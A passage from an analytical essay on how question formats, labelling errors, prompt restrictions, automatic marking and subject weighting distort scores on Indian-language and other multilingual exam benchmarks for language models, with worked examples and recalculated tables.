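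A Bodo item that asks candidates to put four kinds of song in time order is far easier to answer from partial knowledge. No two options begin with the same kind of song or end with the same kind, so a candidate who knows only which comes first, or only which comes last, can pick the right answer. The difficulty of a sequencing item, like that of a matching item, depends heavily on how the examiner arranged the wrong options.

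Some sequencing items can also be answered from the relationships between the people listed. One in ParamBench asks for the chronological order of four singers: Khuda Baksh, Ghulam Abbas, Faiyaz Khan and Sharafat Hussain. Ghulam Abbas taught Faiyaz Khan, which leaves two answer options. One of these puts Sharafat Hussain first, although he belongs to a later generation, so the other is correct. A candidate who knows the family tradition can answer without knowing any birth dates. A model may answer wrongly because it doesn't know who these singers were, so a wrong answer doesn't show that it is bad at ordering things in time.

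Haladyna's 2022 survey of question formats does not list sequencing, although he suggests that examiners can test knowledge of a procedure by asking students to identify the correct set of steps. His findings on other formats do not reliably indicate how hard people find sequencing questions.

### Assertion-reason

The University of Bristol's *Examples of question styles that can be used to address higher levels* describes the full version of an assertion-reason item, in which the word "because" links the assertion (A) to the reason (R). The student judges whether each is true, then decides whether R explains A.

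Many assertion-reason exam items don't test whether the reason explains the assertion. In a Gujarati item from IndicParam's appendix, the assertion is that the word *vadatovyaghat* (self-contradiction) is a compound whose middle word has dropped out, and the reason is that every member of such a compound has equal weight. The instruction tells candidates to examine the statements for a causal relation, but the only options are "both true", "both false", "A true, R false" and "A false, R true". The key is "both false". Candidates only need to judge each statement separately, so the item amounts to two true-or-false questions that share one mark. The Santali and Bodo examples in the appendix work the same way.

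Under this version, knowing whether one statement is true leaves two options. If a candidate has a 0.3 probability of knowing whether each statement is true, they know both 9% of the time, exactly one 42% of the time and neither 49% of the time. Their expected accuracy is therefore 0.09 + 0.42/2 + 0.49/4, or about 42%, which is lower than for a plain item.

Other items do ask about the explanation. One ParamBench item pairs the assertion that we must accept the existence of atoms with the reason that a dyad has parts. In Indian atomism, a dyad is the smallest compound and is made of two atoms. Both statements are true, and the reason supports the assertion because whatever has parts must consist of something smaller. A candidate who had memorised both statements but did not understand the argument would still have to guess between two options.

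Assertion-reason questions of this kind have five possible answers, because when both statements are true, the reason may or may not explain the assertion. The questions have only four options, and the examples in ParamBench leave out "both false". A candidate who knows that the reason is false can therefore choose "assertion true, reason false" without judging the assertion. This makes the difficulty depend on which option is correct. Suppose a candidate has a 0.3 probability of being able to make each judgement, and otherwise guesses among the remaining options. The candidate will be right 49% of the time if the assertion is true and the reason is false, but only 32% of the time if both are true and the reason explains the assertion, because that answer requires a third judgement.

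People don't always find the explanation step harder. *Two-tier* items, which are closely related to assertion-reason items, ask for a fact and then the reason for it. *Is it harder to know or to reason?* analyses students' answers to two science tests of this kind. Students found the reasons harder than the facts in every topic on one test, but the other showed no consistent pattern. Examiners therefore can't assume that an item about reasons tests deeper understanding than one about facts, and neither can anyone interpreting a model's score.

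Another weakness of assertion-reason questions is that they all use the same four answer phrases, whereas the options in matching and sequencing questions change with every item. A model can be biased toward one phrase for reasons unrelated to the subject, and its score then depends on how often that phrase is the correct answer.

Take an invented set of 100 assertion-reason items:

| Option wording | Items with this key | Score of a model that always picks it |
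|---|---|---|
| Both true, R explains A | 40 | 40% |
| Both true, R does not explain A | 25 | 25% |
| A true, R false | 20 | 20% |
| A false, R true | 15 | 15% |

None of these four models uses any subject knowledge, yet their scores differ by up to 25 points. A model that picked at random would score about 25% with any answer key. Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the preference is for the phrase, not its letter. The benchmark's builder would have to make each phrase correct equally often, or report the score from always choosing the best single phrase next to the models' scores.

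The ParamBench scores suggest this is a real concern. Gemma3-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 39.1% on assertion-reason questions and between 18% and 24% on every other type, as would happen if the model favoured one phrase and the answer keys were uneven. Counting the keys in the released data would show whether they are.

Haladyna considers random guessing an overrated threat to test scores, and on large sets of items he is right. A model that guessed randomly on IndicParam's 811 assertion-reason items would almost always score within three points of 25%, so readers can take guessing into account. It is harder to account for a model's preference that happens to match the answer key, or for options that can be eliminated by knowing one fact. WGU Labs makes a similar point about human learners in *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, arguing that if people who know nothing can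 find the answer, the question is measuring something else, such as test-taking skill.

### Finding the incorrect statement

In this type of question, the candidate picks the one false option out of four, or the one that doesn't belong in a group with the other three. A Marathi question in IndicParam asks which of four plays Vijay Tendulkar did not write, and the correct answer is *Suryasta*.

A candidate can pick out *Suryasta* either by knowing that someone else wrote it or by recognising the other three plays as Tendulkar's. If the candidate has a 0.3 probability of knowing whether Tendulkar wrote each play, and guesses among the remaining options, the expected accuracy is 55%. Elimination also works on a plain item, but only if the candidate knows enough about the wrong options to reject them. Here the wrong options are true statements, the kind that textbooks and encyclopedias print.

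In *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, Chiavaroli (2017) cites a review in which 31 of 35 textbook authors advised against negatively worded questions. Some students, including some who do well on the rest of the paper, overlook the "not" and answer as if the question were positive, even when the word is highlighted. Chiavaroli also points out that candidates can't work out the answer before reading the options, because any of countless false statements could be the answer.

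The evidence that people find negative questions harder is weak. Chiavaroli reports a first-year medical exam in which 292 students averaged 77.4% on the 41 negative questions and 76.8% on the 59 positive ones. However, 29% of the negative questions fell below the usual minimum for discrimination, against 19% of the positive ones. *The Effective Use of Negative Stems and "All of the Above" in Multiple-Choice Tests in College Courses*, which analyses 545 questions from one teacher's science courses, finds no difference in difficulty or discrimination. Averages can hide the problem, though, because questions made easy by an absurd false statement may offset others that students misread.

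In *Negation in Stems of Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Harasym, Doran and colleagues compared questions that ask for the one false statement with versions that ask students to mark every true one. They concluded that the negative form overestimates what students know. A student who spots the false statement gets full credit without showing any knowledge of the other three. Similarly, a model that picks *Suryasta* as the play Tendulkar did not write may know who wrote it but nothing about Tendulkar's work.

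### Doubtful labels

Scores for each question type are reliable only if the labels are correct, and some labels in IndicParam's appendix look wrong. Five of the 36 examples are labelled as sequencing items, but two of them are other types of question. One is a Sanskrit matching item that pairs entries such as the dialogue of Sarama and the Panis with the texts they come from. Its options are strings of digits such as "2 3 4 1", which may be why an annotator took it for an ordering task. The other is a Dogri item about who wrote *Ik Ladai Hor* and *Banjar*. Two of its options give the same two names in opposite orders, so the order of the names matters, but nothing has to be put in sequence.

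The label for incorrect statements is also inconsistent. The question about Tendulkar's plays is labelled plain multiple choice, but an Odia question that asks in the same way which play Byomakesh Tripathy did not write is labelled as finding the incorrect statement. Use of the label also varies by language. In Dogri, 231 of 1,027 items carry it, while Bodo and Maithili have none among about 1,300 items each. Examiners for different languages may have different habits, but annotators may also have filed the same kind of question under different types.

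Some items belong to two types. One ParamBench item lists four inscriptions, each with a name beside it, and the task is to find the wrong pair. Maheshwari and colleagues label it as finding the incorrect statement, but answering it requires the same knowledge as a matching item. If each item gets only one label, two annotators could reasonably choose different ones.

Wrong labels mostly make question types look more alike than they are. If a model scores 50% on true sequencing items and 65% on matching items, and a fifth of the items labelled as sequencing are really matching items, its reported sequencing score would be 53%. An error of this size would matter little across 856 sequencing items, but it could matter a great deal within one language. Santali has only six sequencing items and two incorrect-statement items, so a single wrong label could change the score for either type greatly.

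Labels also differ between benchmarks. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) sorts 74,166 English and Hindi questions from Indian exams into six types as well, but it includes reading comprehension and has no category for incorrect statements. A question like the one about Tendulkar would presumably count as plain multiple choice there, along with more than 90% of the items. "Multiple choice" scores in BhashaBench and IndicParam would therefore cover different kinds of question.

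## How the mix of question types changes a score

When every question counts equally, each question type affects a model's overall score in proportion to its number of questions. Plain multiple choice makes up 62% of the questions in ParamBench, 73% in IndicParam and more than 90% in BhashaBench. Two models that are good at different question types can therefore rank in a different order from one benchmark to the next because of the mix alone.

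### A lead that disappears

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B beats Google's smaller Gemma3-27B by 57.8% to 56.6% on ParamBench's plain multiple-choice items, but scores lower overall. Maheshwari and colleagues publish the number of items of each type and each model's accuracy on them, so the overall scores can be recalculated. The last column below is the gap between the two models on each question type, multiplied by that type's share of the benchmark.

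| Question type | Items | Gemma3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Effect on Llama's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | 10,668 | 56.6% | 57.8% | +0.74 |
| Matching | 2,227 | 52.7% | 41.9% | −1.39 |
| Assertion-reason | 1,855 | 60.5% | 61.8% | +0.14 |
| Incorrect statement | 1,407 | 60.4% | 45.7% | −1.20 |
| Sequencing | 1,072 | 50.1% | 49.0% | −0.07 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 46 | 58.7% | 54.3% | −0.01 |
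| All items | 17,275 | 56.4% | 54.6% | −1.79 |

Llama loses 2.6 points to Gemma on matching and incorrect-statement items, which make up a fifth of the benchmark, and gains back far less on the other types. With IndicParam's mix of question types and the same accuracy on each type, Gemma's overall lead would shrink from 1.8 points to 0.7. Llama would lead if plain items made up more than about 85% of the questions, as they do in BhashaBench.

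Llama's 1.2-point lead on plain items could be luck, since with 10,668 items the margin of error on a gap between two models is about 1.3 points if their mistakes are independent. Its deficits on matching (10.8 points) and incorrect statements (14.7 points) are too large to be luck.

Aya-32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, also leads Qwen3-30B-A3B on plain items, by 50.1% to 48.7%, but trails it overall, by 46.7% to 48.5%. Aya-32B's accuracy on matching is 29.3%, not far above chance.

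Maheshwari and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to instruction tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from examples to carry out requests. One comparison in their data supports this. Sarvam-M is Mistral-Small-3.1 with further training for Indian languages, so the two models start from the same knowledge. After the extra training, the score rose from 44.9% to 51.6% on assertion-reason items and fell from 52.4% to 44.1% on incorrect-statement items. A change in subject knowledge is unlikely to explain both results. A change in which answers the model tends to choose seems a better explanation, especially for assertion-reason items, which reuse the same four answer phrases.

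### The same types in a second benchmark

If Llama were simply bad at matching, it should also do badly on the matching items in IndicParam, which also come from UGC-NET. It doesn't. Maheshwari and colleagues report these accuracies for IndicParam, in per cent:

| Question type | Items | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiple choice | 9,653 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 38.1 |
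| Matching | 1,185 | 41.3 | 47.2 | 39.7 | 32.8 |
| Sequencing | 856 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Assertion-reason | 811 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Incorrect statement | 545 | 43.3 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 36.3 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 157 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 34.4 | 38.9 |

Here Llama beats Gemma on matching questions by almost 7 points, but it trailed by almost 11 in ParamBench. Its deficit in ParamBench therefore depended partly on the items, their subjects or their language, and a single benchmark can't show which.

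Matching isn't reliably harder than plain multiple choice. GPT-5 scored 4.8 points lower on it, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 4 points higher, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the best model overall, scored 65.6% on matching and 57.2% on plain items. This may be partly because each answer option lists a full set of pairs, so knowing one pair can eliminate every wrong option. The ranking of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also depends on the mix. They would tie in a benchmark with one matching item for every two plain ones.

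Both sets of results are dated, because newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which were released in 2025 or earlier. The test conditions were also restrictive. Each prompt allowed only a single letter as the answer, and Maheshwari and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-30B-A3B and set gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to low reasoning. They describe the marking for IndicParam in two ways. In one place the open models write out an answer, and in another the test compares the probabilities of the options. This matters for weak models, which lose marks for unreadable answers only under the first method.

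### Comparing languages with different mixes

IndicParam's mix of question types also varies by language. Plain multiple choice makes up 98% of the Maithili items, 37% of the Bodo, 33% of the Gujarati and 22% of the Dogri. GPT-5 does better on plain items than on most other types, so the mix should raise its Maithili score relative to its Dogri score.

Demographers use *standardisation* to compare death rates in old and young populations, and the same method applies here. It weights GPT-5's accuracy on each question type across the whole benchmark by each language's mix of types. This gives the expected score for each language if the mix were the only difference between the languages.

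The expected score for Maithili is 46.0%. In Dogri, 22% of the items are plain and another 22% ask for the incorrect statement. Nearly all the rest should be matching, assertion-reason or sequencing items. GPT-5 scored between 41% and 42% on each of these three types, so the split among them has little effect on the expected score.

| | Maithili | Dogri |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plain multiple choice | 98% | 22% |
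| Score expected from the mix | 46.0% | 42.9% |
| Actual score | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Difference in points | −2.6 | +2.8 |

Based on the mix of question types alone, Maithili would score about 3 points higher than Dogri, but Dogri scored 2.3 points higher. Adjusting for the mix would widen Dogri's lead to 5.4 points.

But that correction may be too large, because the accuracies behind it combine all the languages. Bodo, Gujarati and Dogri supply about two thirds of the items that are not plain multiple choice, and GPT-5 did poorly in Bodo (31.6%) and Gujarati (40.0%). If every question type were equally hard for GPT-5 within each language, its accuracy on those items would still be about 42%, assuming the remaining third are spread evenly over the other languages. Its actual accuracy on them is 42.0%. GPT-5's apparent weakness on these types could therefore come entirely from the languages that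 use them most.

Dogri's real advantage is thus between 2.3 points, if question type makes no difference, and 5.4 points. The lower figure is within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for two sets of this size. Narrowing the range would require the accuracy for each question type within each language, but Maheshwari and colleagues report accuracy by type and by language separately.

### Do models struggle with order in time?

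Sequencing was the worst question type on ParamBench for only two of the 16 models, Gemma3-27B and the small Sarvam-1, while matching was the worst for seven. Mistral-Small-3.1 did about as well on sequencing (51.0%) as on plain items (51.9%), with no real difference on 1,072 items. Other large models did worse on sequencing than on plain items, Llama-3.3-70B by 8.8 points and Aya-32B by 16.6. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that all models struggle with sequencing, and they blame a lack of training in temporal reasoning about Indian subjects. Their results don't show that all models struggle with it, and weak reasoning about time is only one possible cause of the lower scores.

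The mix of subjects is another possible explanation for Gemma3-27B's score on sequencing questions. The two sequencing examples that Maheshwari and colleagues print are both about music, and ask for the order of four treatises and of four singers. The model scored 36.3% on music. If a third of the sequencing questions came from subjects where it scores about this low, and the rest from subjects where it scores 57%, it would get about 50% on sequencing even if putting items in order added no difficulty. Its actual score was 50.1%. Comparing question types within each subject would test this explanation.

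The letter-only prompt may also lower scores on sequencing questions more than on other types. A person asked to order four books might recall a rough date for each and then compare the dates. A model that must answer with only a letter and has its reasoning mode off has to do all of this before it writes anything. Plain items often need only one fact, so the prompt should affect them less.

Two sets of sequencing questions can differ in difficulty even if only the arrangement of the wrong options differs. Label errors like those in IndicParam's appendix probably did not create the gap, but they make its size less certain.

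IndicParam also gives little support to the claim that models have a specific problem with time. GPT-5 scored almost the same on sequencing, matching and assertion-reason items, and Llama-3.3-70B did slightly better on sequencing than on plain items. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the exception, scoring 6 points lower on sequencing. To show such a problem, a researcher would have to give models the same facts in two forms, for example by asking for the date of each book and then for the order, and let them write out their working.

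### What a letter-only rule costs

Letting models reason in writing doesn't always raise their scores. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), the 44-language forerunner of INCLUDE-2.0, tested two prompts on 22,635 exam questions. One gave the model five solved examples, and the other gave none but told it to think step by step. With instructions in the language of the question, GPT-4o rose from 77.3% with the examples to 79.0% with the step-by-step prompt, but Llama-3.1-70B fell from 70.6% to 60.6% and Qwen2.5-14B from 61.4% to 47.3%.

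These results are hard to attribute to reasoning alone, because the second prompt also removed the examples. Five solved questions give a model the expected answer format, and a model that writes a long explanation may never state its choice clearly. GPT-4o gained most on professional and STEM exams and least on licences and the humanities. If that pattern holds for newer models, requiring letter-only answers would understate their ability in medicine or physics more than in literature. Sequencing questions about literature fall somewhere in between, since they require literary facts and a few steps of comparison.

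Greek exams show a sharper contrast between question types. In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) tested four open models on entrance papers for selective state schools and on the Panhellenics, the national university entrance exams. On the school mathematics papers, Qwen3-32B scored 52.1% on closed questions and 88.9% on open ones, while Gemma-4-26B scored 56.3% and 87.0%. Kyriazi and colleagues suggest that larger models can set out their reasoning correctly but have trouble using it to choose an option.

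The prompt for closed questions asked for only the label of the correct option, without any working, while the prompt for open questions told the model to solve the problem step by step and show its calculations. This difference might be a simpler explanation for much of the 37-point gap. But the two sets contain different questions, and another language model marked the open answers and could award partial credit, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the prompts.

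Familiarity with the answer format also affects scores. When Kyriazi and colleagues put five invented examples before the closed Panhellenic questions, every model's score rose by 5.7 to 8.5 points. The examples showed the models how to reply, and are unlikely to have taught them much biology or history. The gains were larger than the gap between Llama and Gemma in ParamBench.

### Trimming every item to four options

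Exam questions vary in their number of answer options. For their standard test sets, Romanou and colleagues omitted questions with fewer than four options and cut those with more down to four, to match earlier benchmarks such as MMLU. A random guess is then equally likely to be right on every question, and one script can mark them all.

Deleting a wrong option makes a question easier. A model that knows the answers to half of a set of five-option questions and guesses the rest would score 60%. With one wrong option deleted from each question, it would score 62.5%. The gain is larger if the deleted option is the one that tempts people most, and smaller if nobody would have chosen it, so which option is deleted matters as much as how many are. Omitting questions with fewer options removes whole exams made up of true-or-false or three-option questions, along with any local knowledge they covered.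 Rescaling the score, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues did for the Spanish entrance questions, avoids both problems because it keeps every question as the examiner wrote it.

For BhashaBench, Devane and colleagues excluded questions with images or more than four options. Most of the remaining questions were plain multiple choice, so scores for other types can rest on very few items. On assertion-reason questions about Ayurveda, traditional Indian medicine, DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.67% and GPT-4o 62.96%. Those percentages match 18 and 17 correct answers out of 27, so a single question may separate the two models. The top score for sequencing questions in law, 71.43%, matches 5 out of 7. Devane and colleagues also used a language model, guided by hand-picked examples, to assign the question types, and any wrong labels could noticeably change the scores of such small groups.

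Builders can also convert one question type into another, as Lothritz and Cabot did with the open Luxembourgish questions. That conversion requires writing wrong answers, and the difficulty of the new item depends on how plausible they are. A matching item could become several plain questions, one for each pair. A model could then no longer get the whole item right by knowing one pair, but matching items would count for more of the score. If every matching item in ParamBench has four pairs, splitting them would produce 8,908 plain questions and raise the share that comes from matching items from 13% to 37%. The builder would have to count each group of four as one item to keep the original balance.

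### Open answers depend on the marker

Kyriazi and colleagues kept most of the Greek examiners' questions but left out the essays because they have no official answers. Of the 1,318 public questions from the Panhellenics, 891 are open, 386 are closed and 41 are "structured", meaning the answer is a word, a short phrase or a set of pairings. The matching questions have no coded options to choose from. One in biology asks the candidate to assign each of seven entries to one of three categories.

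All four models did worst on the structured questions, where the highest score was 28.7%. That fits the idea that matching is much harder without options, but the marking was also strict. A script cleaned up the formatting and compared each answer with the key, so a model could lose the mark by phrasing a correct answer differently. Adding five examples to the prompt lowered the scores of the two smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 11.9% to 0.4%, perhaps because the long prompt distracted it from the required format. With only 41 questions, these figures are imprecise.

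For the open answers, Kyriazi and colleagues compared two automatic markers. *BERTScore* uses a language model's internal representations of words to measure how similar an answer is to the reference answer. Their *LLM judge* was Gemma-3-27B, instructed to act as a strict Greek examiner and award 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 according to a marking guide. The Panhellenic results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Closed questions | Open questions, BERTScore | Open questions, LLM judge |
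|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 65.7 | 30.8 |
| KriKri-8B | 56.7 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 72.5 | 66.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.1 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

KriKri-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training in Greek. That training appears to add 7 points on closed questions, nothing under BERTScore and almost 29 points under the judge's scoring. The top two models also change order, with Gemma first on closed questions and Qwen narrowly first on the judged ones.

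BERTScore is the least credible of the three measures. Its scores for the four models fall within three points of one another, although the models differ greatly in size and in command of Greek. In one mathematics question, two children have 27 sweets between them, one gives some to the other, and the pupil must work out how many each had at first. Llama-3.1-8B gave the numbers after the exchange, 15 and 12. The judge gave this answer 0, but BERTScore gave it 0.71, apparently because the answer shares words and numbers with the solution.

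The judge also makes mistakes. When Gemma-4-26B was asked which word a pronoun in a passage of Plato refers to, it named the wrong one and discussed the passage in general. The judge called the answer incorrect but gave it 0.25, although it had been instructed to give wrong answers 0. This leniency probably helps fluent models most, since they can always write something relevant. Human marks for a sample of the answers would show how large the effect is.

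Strict comparison with the answer key errs the other way, giving scores that are too low. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a set of 3,471 question-and-answer pairs about India in 20 parallel languages, compares an LLM judge with string matching, in which a script looks for the exact text of the correct answer. String matching gave scores 17 to 25 points lower, and the difference was largest where an Indian-language word has several accepted spellings. In ParamBench, by contrast, the whole mix of question types changed the gap between Llama and Gemma by 3 points. Adding open questions to avoid the quirks of multiple choice therefore introduces a larger source of error, unless the answers are marked as carefully as the questions are written.

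### One format or several

A single question format is better for comparing many languages. Every item then has the same chance level and marking rule, and a language's score doesn't depend on how often its exams use matching questions. IndicParam mixes formats, and readers cannot tell from its published tables whether GPT-5 is weak on certain question types or weak in the languages that use them. Plain multiple choice is the obvious format because nearly every exam has some. It also gives more items per subject, which narrows the margin of error.

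The case for mixing question types is stronger within one language. A benchmark that claims to represent an exam should include the types of question the exam uses, and the Greek results suggest that closed questions can hide most of the difference between a model trained in the language and one that isn't. Removing types such as incorrect-statement questions from ParamBench would have hidden a difference between models without making the ranking more correct. Llama-3.3-70B got fewer than half of the incorrect-statement questions right, while Gemma3-27B got 60%. That difference matters to anyone who wants a model to check students' work for errors.

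A mix of question types is useful only if readers can see the score for each type. A sensible compromise is to compare languages by accuracy on plain multiple choice, and to list the other types separately with their item counts and the best score possible from giving the same answer every time. The results for each type also need to be broken down by subject and language. If a total for "sequencing" combines music and law in Hindi, or Bodo and Sanskrit, readers can't tell whether the format or the material made the questions difficult.

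## How subjects are divided and averaged

How a benchmark divides its questions into subjects determines how many questions each subject's score is based on. It also affects the overall score if that is a subject-weighted average.

### Where the subjects come from

Maheshwari and colleagues could take most of ParamBench's 21 subjects from the exam, because UGC-NET has a separate test for each discipline. Exams from many countries don't share such a list. For INCLUDE, Romanou and colleagues sorted 1,926 exams by title into 58 fields, which they adapted from Wikipedia's outline of academic disciplines. This took much less work than labelling almost 200,000 questions individually, but it gives every question in an exam the same label. Some titles name a kind of exam instead of a subject. For example, "medical license" comes under "Other", with driving and fishing licences, although medicine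 is a field within health education. In INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues gave each question its own label.

Tabassum and colleagues started from the inconsistent subject labels on Pakistani school papers and question-bank websites. They merged "Everyday Science" with "General Science", and "maths" with "General Mathematics" and *riazi*, the Urdu word for mathematics. Annotators moved another 141 items to a different subject. The final 26 subjects are grouped into five domains. Social Sciences has eleven subjects, while "Other" has one, general knowledge.

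In BhashaBench, Devane and colleagues divide four domains into 91 subjects: 30 in finance, 25 in agriculture, 20 in law and 16 in Ayurveda. About 30% of the questions had no subject label, so the open model gpt-oss-120b, which came third on the benchmark, assigned one. Its labels can't affect its overall score, but they could distort its scores by subject, because it may have mislabelled some questions after misreading them and would probably answer those wrongly too.

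| Benchmark | Subjects | Broader groups | Items | Average items per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 | 4 | 15,908 | 279 |
| ParamBench | 21 | none | 17,275 | 823 |
| UrduMMLU | 26 | 5 | 26,389 | 1,015 |
| BhashaBench | 91 | 4 | 74,166 | 815 |
| INCLUDE | 58 | 8 | 197,243 | 3,401 |

The averages hide large differences in the number of items per subject. INCLUDE covers 44 languages, with about 77 items per field in each. Urdu literature alone has 5,859 items, 22% of UrduMMLU. The largest finance subject in BhashaBench is "Problem Solving", with 5,686 items. It is more a skill than a subject, and it probably overlaps with the next largest, "Mathematics for Finance".

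### Four music subjects or one

Maheshwari and colleagues list four subjects that deal with music: general music, Karnatak music, percussion instruments and Rabindra Sangeet. They acknowledge the overlap but keep the four apart to allow a finer analysis. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of four of the larger models they tested:

| Subject | Gemma3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Aya-32B |
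|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current affairs | 90.0 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Comparative religion | 70.3 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 64.6 |
| Defence studies | 70.2 | 67.4 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| Education | 65.1 | 62.1 | 59.4 | 52.5 |
| Sociology | 63.1 | 63.1 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| Yoga | 63.1 | 62.8 | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Anthropology | 60.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 44.7 |
| Tribal language | 59.1 | 59.1 | 54.5 | 53.7 |
| Psychology | 57.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 43.8 |
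| Economics | 56.3 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 45.2 |
| Political science | 55.2 | 52.3 | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| Philosophy | 53.5 | 53.7 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| History | 52.0 | 49.9 | 42.2 | 42.9 |
| Indian culture | 51.9 | 50.3 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| Archaeology | 51.6 | 47.9 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Drama and theatre | 51.2 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| Law | 48.2 | 48.5 | 41.9 | 41.1 |
| Rabindra Sangeet | 36.9 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.6 |
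| Music | 36.3 | 35.8 | 30.3 | 35.6 |
| Percussion instruments | 35.9 | 33.7 | 34.1 | 33.7 |
| Karnatak music | 33.5 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 32.4 |

Gemma3-27B's published overall score of 56.4% weights every question equally, so it doesn't depend on how the questions are divided into subjects. Weighting every subject equally gives an average of 55.3%, with the four music subjects accounting for 19% of the weight. Combining them into one subject, with a score of about 35.7%, raises the average to 58.6%.

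If a builder merges *k* of *K* subjects and the merged subject scores *m*, the average of its parts, the overall average rises from *A* by (*k* − 1)(*A* − *m*)/(*K* − *k* + 1). For music this is 3 × 19.6/18, or 3.3 points. Merging history, Indian culture and archaeology, which also overlap, would add only 0.4 points, because Gemma3-27B scores about 52% on each, close to its overall average.

Merging the music subjects raises the averages of all eight larger models and leaves their order unchanged, because none of them does well on music. Splitting a subject can change the order. Current affairs is the easiest subject, and Aya-32B leads Qwen3-30B-A3B on it by 12 points. Suppose that Maheshwari and colleagues had divided it four ways, as they did music, and that each model scored the same on every part:

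| Average | Gemma3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Aya-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-weighted | 56.4 | 54.6 | 48.5 | 46.7 |
| Subject-weighted, 21 subjects | 55.3 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| Music merged, 18 subjects | 58.6 | 56.8 | 50.3 | 48.3 |
| Current affairs split, 24 subjects | 59.6 | 58.2 | 49.9 | 50.3 |

With a hypothetical split into 24 subjects, Aya-32B would overtake Qwen3-30B-A3B. Experiments on real benchmarks show effects of a similar size. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares several ways of sampling test items. Across sampling methods, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.4 points in English and 5.0 points in Korean. The most affected Korean score moved by 7.25 points.

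### Sampling error and the size of a subject

Dividing subjects finely leaves fewer items in each and makes each score less certain. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Yoga, the smallest subject in ParamBench, has 330 items, so Gemma3-27B's yoga score of 63.1% has a margin of 5.2 points either way. The margin is about 3.4 points for a subject of median size (833 items) and 2.7 for education (1,199 items). Halving the margin requires four times as many items. At a score of 50%, a margin of 10 points requires 96 items, 5 points requires 384 and 3 points requires 1,067.

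The margin of error for the gap between two subjects is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so it is larger than the margin for either score. Gemma3-27B scored 3.1 points higher on yoga than on anthropology. If anthropology has about 833 items, the margin for that gap is 6.2 points, so there is no good evidence that the model is better at yoga. The 14.9-point gap between yoga and law is far too large to be due to chance.

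By the same test, Gemma3-27B's scores on the four music subjects are indistinguishable. The widest gap, between Rabindra Sangeet and Karnatak music, is 3.4 points. The margin of error would be larger, at 3.8 points, even if both subjects had 1,199 items, the most of any subject.

The largest gap between subjects in a table needs a stricter test, because the 21 subjects form 210 pairs. If a model were equally good at every subject, about ten pairs would still show a gap outside the 95% margin. Comparing two models on one subject is easier, because both answer the same items and only the items on which they differ matter. In yoga, the 0.3-point gap between Gemma3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B is one question.

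A gap between subject scores can also be too large to be chance and still have little to do with the subjects themselves, because the questions may differ in type or exam level. In UrduMMLU, only 16 of the 5,113 STEM items are labelled grade 11 or 12, while social sciences supply 66% of the grade 11 items and 71% of the grade 12 items. Models may therefore score higher in STEM partly because its questions come from easier exams.

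Small subjects are a problem in benchmarks that cover many languages. The standard test set for INCLUDE has at most 550 questions per language, of which 50 are on STEM. GPT-4o scored 32.0% on STEM in Armenian, which would be 16 out of 50. The margin of error is 13 points, so the result is compatible with blind guessing. In Estonian it scored 100% on the group that combines business and health. The usual formula gives a perfect score a margin of zero, even if there were only a few questions. The *Wilson interval* is a better method for small groups. For 10 correct answers out of 10, it runs from 72% to 100%.

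Builders with a large pool of items can also measure how few items a subject can safely have. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) proposes the *minimum detectable ability difference*, the smallest gap between two models on a full benchmark at which a reduced version still ranks them in the same order with a chosen reliability, such as 80% of the time. If that gap is 10 points, the reduced version can't reliably rank two models that are 4 points apart.

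### What merging hides

Merging subjects gives more stable scores, but it can hide the results that are most useful to a developer. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model on UrduMMLU, scored 92.2% on social sciences with English instructions. That domain includes psychometrics, on which it scored only 57.3%, and no other model did better. The Urdu psychometrics questions are analogies, number series and logical patterns, so they have little in common with geography or civics. The model's 85.2% on the humanities combines 95.0% on Islamic studies with 80.3% on Urdu literature. Literature has 5,859 items and a margin of error of only one point, so reporting it separately loses almost no stability.

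A single average is also a poor guide to how models rank on a particular subject. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, both from 2026, use MMLU results for 15 models, with 100 versions of the prompt for each question. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* shows two subjects in which the models rank differently than they do by overall average. It recommends giving each model a range of plausible ranks in each subject and combining those ranges into one for the whole benchmark. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* draws 100 questions at random from each subject to make subjects comparable. This removes the advantage of large subjects, but each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points for a single prompt.

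### The same subject in two benchmarks

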